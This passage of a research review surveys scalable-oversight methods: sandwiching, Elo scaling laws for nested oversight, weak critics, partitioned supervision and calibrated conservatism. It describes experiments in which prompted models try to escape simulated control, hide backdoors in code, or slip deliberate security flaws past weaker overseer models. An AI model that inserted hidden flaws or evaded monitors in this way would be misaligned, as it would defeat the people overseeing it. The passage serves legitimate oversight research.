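*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that delegation got every answer wrong on three sets of questions about detecting deception. The model had written subtasks about the topic of each conversation, but none about whether the AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The paper concludes that delegation helps when a task splits into independent problems, and hurts when it requires an overall view or expertise that the workers lack. Reading a scan often requires both an overall view and such expertise.

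Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested a revised method on 3,957 questions that involve judging facts, reasoning and AI behaviour. Gemini split each task, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to human raters. With this help, the accuracy of a vote among three raters rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, so the share of all questions on which raters could have corrected Gemini fell from about 13% to about 8%. The aided and unaided groups may have differed in other ways, so the study can't prove that the help caused the drop. On one dataset, however, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so the raters were mostly reviewing its answers.

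Assistance from the model made people more accurate on average but less useful as a check on that model, which is a serious problem for recursive oversight.

### Sandwiching

To test whether these methods work, researchers need to know the right answer while the overseer doesn't. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to arrange this, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help. The experts grade the result only after the non-experts are satisfied with it.

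In Cotra's example, people with no clinical training would try, without consulting a doctor or the medical literature, to make a language model give only sound medical advice. Doctors would then judge whether they had succeeded. If a method kept passing such tests, people might trust it on tasks for which no experts exist.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with two sets of multiple-choice questions, using the published answers in place of experts.

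| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Long stories, five-minute limit (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote among people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Bowman and colleagues counted only four people's results for each task, excluding a fifth who outscored the model when working alone and so did not qualify as a non-expert. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which a real overseer could not. Even so, when the vote reached maximum confidence on the exam questions, it was right only 81% of the time.

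Medical benchmarks allow the same measurement because they come with expert answers. A general model takes the place of the non-experts, and a specialist takes the place of the model they oversee. CARE's three in-domain test sets qualify as sandwiching tests, and on two of them the combined system beat both GPT-5 and the specialists. VQA-Med-2019 does not qualify, because GPT-5 was stronger than the specialists there.

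Benchmarks also make it easy to break the rule that experts stay out until the end. If developers try several prompts on labelled questions and keep the best one, they have used expert help that a real overseer would lack.

### How oversight depends on the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chances change as the model it oversees becomes more capable. They set up games between an overseer, which they call the Guard, and an opponent trying to defeat it, called Houdini. They gave each model an Elo rating, the system used in chess, for each role. If the ratings are E_G and E_H, the overseer wins with probability

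1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives it 9%.

Engels and colleagues then related skill in each game to general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They modeled skill as flat until an AI is capable enough to play, then rising in a straight line, then level once further ability no longer helps. Not every game showed all three stages.

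They also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The table gives the estimated chance that the whole chain succeeds across a 400-point gap in general ability, using the best number of steps.

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the truthful side | 51.7% |
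| Backdoor Code | Detect a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

Nesting helps only under certain conditions. Suppose overseers and opponents gain skill at the same rate as general ability rises. Let a be the overseer's rating advantage when both have equal general ability, and let G be the total gap. With n equal steps, the formulas that Engels and colleagues give reduce to

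P(success) = [1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − a)/400))]ⁿ.

If the game favours the overseer by 800 points and the gap is 1,200, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, two steps 58%, and seven steps 83%. Beyond seven, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. If the game favours the opponent by 100 points and the gap is 400, a single step succeeds 5% of the time and two steps only 2%, because dividing the gap doesn't help an overseer that would lose to an opponent of its own level.

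In the four games, more oversight steps helped where overseers gained skill faster than opponents. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained skill faster, so extra steps helped only across a limited range of gaps between overseer and opponent. Stronger opponents mostly got better at writing backdoors that worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker opponents.

These percentages are rough because the experiments covered only single steps and the calculation treats the steps of a chain as independent. The opponents had also been prompted to deceive. The results don't transfer directly to specialist models, because a single scale of general ability describes them poorly. CARE's specialists would rank far below GPT-5 on such a scale, yet they beat it by 15 points on SLAKE. The advice to choose tasks that favour the overseer still applies, and it supports asking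 a general model to check consistency rather than reread the scan.

### Weak critics

In all these methods, the overseer eventually has to judge the work. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the overseer is a weak model that only has to suggest how to revise a strong model's answer, for example by checking a boundary case or a missing condition. The strong model then writes a new answer. The weak model doesn't need to know the right answer, choose between answers or find every error, as long as its suggestion isn't misleading.

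Jin and colleagues tested this on instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and competition mathematics (AIME). The critic could solve only 40% of the mathematics problems itself.

| Test | Strong model, one try | With critique, one try | Strong model, any of 16 tries right | With critique, any of 16 tries right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
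| Science | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Mathematics | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

On a single try, only the gain on instructions is large, and the mathematics gain is two problems out of 60. The last two columns count a question as solved if any of the 16 answers is right, so they show what is possible for someone who can recognise the right answer.

Critique also gives the strong model a second attempt each time, so eight tries with critique take about as many strong-model answers as 16 without. When the number of answers is matched this way, critique still does better on instructions (88.1% against 77.8%) and science (86.4% against 83.8%), but worse on mathematics (85.0% against 86.7%).

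The study never has the strong model revise its answer without a critique, so the value of the critic's advice is uncertain. Jin and colleagues tried reusing the worst critiques, choosing ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one where such critiques existed. With these critiques and 16 tries, the strong model still reached 88.0% on instructions, so revising alone may account for much of the gain there. In science it reached 83.3%, slightly below its score without critique, so the content of the critique mattered.

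Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to do without the critic. For each question, the strong model writes several answers, the weak model criticises them, and the strong model revises. The researchers keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant. The strong model then acts as its own teacher. As teacher it has the critique, and as student it doesn't. At each position in the original answer, both give probabilities for the next word (strictly, the next token), and training reduces

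KL(student's probabilities ‖ teacher's probabilities),

a measure of how far the first set is from the second. The student gradually learns to write as if it had already received the criticism. The improved model then produces new answers with new mistakes for the critic to work on.

On instructions, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and stayed there. On science, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell back to 39.3% by the end of training. The science figures come from only 121 questions, and anyone who wanted to stop training at the peak would need correct answers to identify it.

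Jin and colleagues present the method for situations where reliable labels may be unavailable, but their filter also needs correct answers, because they check every revised answer for correctness before using the critique. Their training results therefore show that a weak critic can make good use of labels, but do not show that it can replace them. The tests without training are better evidence for weak criticism, because they need labels only for the final grading.

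### Experts who can only rule answers out

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy using judgements that require even less of the supervisor than a critique does. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can still say that it isn't heart disease.

Suppose each question has K possible answers, each belonging to a different expert's field. For each question, the researchers pick one expert at random and ask whether the answer lies in that expert's field. If the expert says no, this rules out one option. Let q be the share of these questions on which the AI avoids the ruled-out option. A right answer always avoids it, while a wrong answer hits it with probability 1/(K − 1). The AI's accuracy A is therefore estimated by

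A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

For example, if an AI answers 1,000 questions with four options each and avoids the ruled-out option 920 times, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.92 − 2 = 76%. As a check, an AI with 760 right answers and 240 wrong ones would choose the ruled-out option about 80 times.

Weaker information means that more of it is needed. To match the precision of ordinary labels, the number of questions has to grow by a factor of

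1 + (K − 2)/A.

That is about 3.6 in the example. It is 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy, roughly as in a test on Japanese financial reports.

The formula also magnifies the experts' mistakes. If 2% of the rulings in the example excluded the true answer, the estimate would fall from 76% to about 72%.

On medical abstracts sorted by type of disease, the estimate was 68.8%, compared with 70.4% from ordinary labels. Yin and colleagues used the known answers to generate the judgments ruling out disease types, so the test shows that the formula works but not how reliably doctors would make those judgments. They also used the estimate to guide programs that design teams of AI agents. On three benchmarks, including the medical abstracts, the resulting teams scored higher than hand-designed ones. The estimate can therefore serve as a training signal even when nobody knows the full answer.

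Unlike amplification, this method doesn't require splitting the task into parts, so it is better suited to perception. But it measures accuracy over many cases. If a cardiologist rules out heart disease for one patient, three other diagnoses remain.

### Calibrated conservatism

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe overseers that score an agent's options but don't choose among them. The agent gives each possible action a a usefulness score U(a). One option, a₀, is a safe default such as doing nothing or asking a person. Each overseer i gives every action a score qᵢ, and the system picks the action with the highest value of

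U(a) − λ Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|.

The sum measures how differently the overseers rate the action and the default. The larger λ is, the more useful an action has to be before the system prefers it to the default. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and adjusts

λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α),

where α is the average loss the designer will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustment. Harm makes the system more cautious, and harmless actions make it slightly less so.

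This is a conformal method, one that uses observed errors to control the error rate without assuming anything about how cases are distributed. After T actions, the average loss is at most

α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1] / T,

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ and λ̄ is the value at which the system always chooses the default. If λ₀ = 0, λ̄ = 3 and η = 0.3, the second term is 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions and keeps shrinking.

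The guarantee requires that the default never causes a loss, that every other action gets a different score from at least one overseer, and that the system learns the true loss after each action. Noisy or delayed feedback weakens the bound but does not eliminate it. HetMedAgent sets its threshold for calling a doctor with a rule of the same form, but it has no comparable guarantee because it learns only from the cases a doctor reviews.

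Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 software repairs. For each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, and about half of its most thorough patches contained a deliberate security flaw. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the patches. For comparison, the last column below gives the calculated success rate of choosing at random between the most thorough patch and the default, at odds that produce the same share of flawed patches.

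| Tolerated share of flawed patches | Actual share | Repairs that worked | Repairs expected from the random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (always the default) | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets, but its repairs worked barely more often than the random mix would have. The guarantee holds even with poor overseers, because the system can always become cautious enough to meet the target. Good overseers are needed to also keep the useful actions, and there is little sign that these overseers did.

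The method did better in a text adventure game in which players can lie, steal and cause harm. With a target of 15%, it cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% and scored as well as the agent without oversight. However, both the loss and the safe default came from a model's own count of violations. Overman and Bayati also warn that controlling an average rate protects poorly against rare catastrophes.

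### Reviewing without deciding

Amplification and recursive reward modelling offer little support for using a supervisor that reviews but doesn't decide. In amplification, the human expert H decides how to combine the subanswers, and in recursive reward modelling, the user's rating is the decision that everything else depends on.

Weak critics fit that role best, because the critic never sets the answer. The untrained results suggest that a model can improve work it couldn't have done, at least when following instructions. But the overseen model has to understand the criticism. CARE's answering model could because it is a VLM, but the plant disease classifiers accept only an image. The overseen model also has to resist bad advice, and the agents Mao and colleagues tested often spoiled correct work after false accusations.

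Calibrated conservatism could work even with simple classifiers. The supervisor would score each candidate diagnosis, a fixed formula would choose, and the safe default would be to refer the case to a doctor. This would suit fields where biopsies, laboratory tests on leaves or similar checks regularly reveal the correct diagnosis. Where the correct diagnosis rarely becomes known, experts who can only rule out diagnoses could at least help measure whether the reviews improve accuracy.

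None of these studies tested a general VLM reviewing specialist models. Even for AI agents, where these methods have a longer track record, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) judges it premature to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and the supervision of individual reasoning steps. An experiment could settle much of the question for specialists by giving one supervisor the same images and specialist answers in each condition, and having it criticise the answers in one, score them in another and replace them in a third. The researchers would count how many wrong answers were corrected and how many correct answers were made wrong in each condition.
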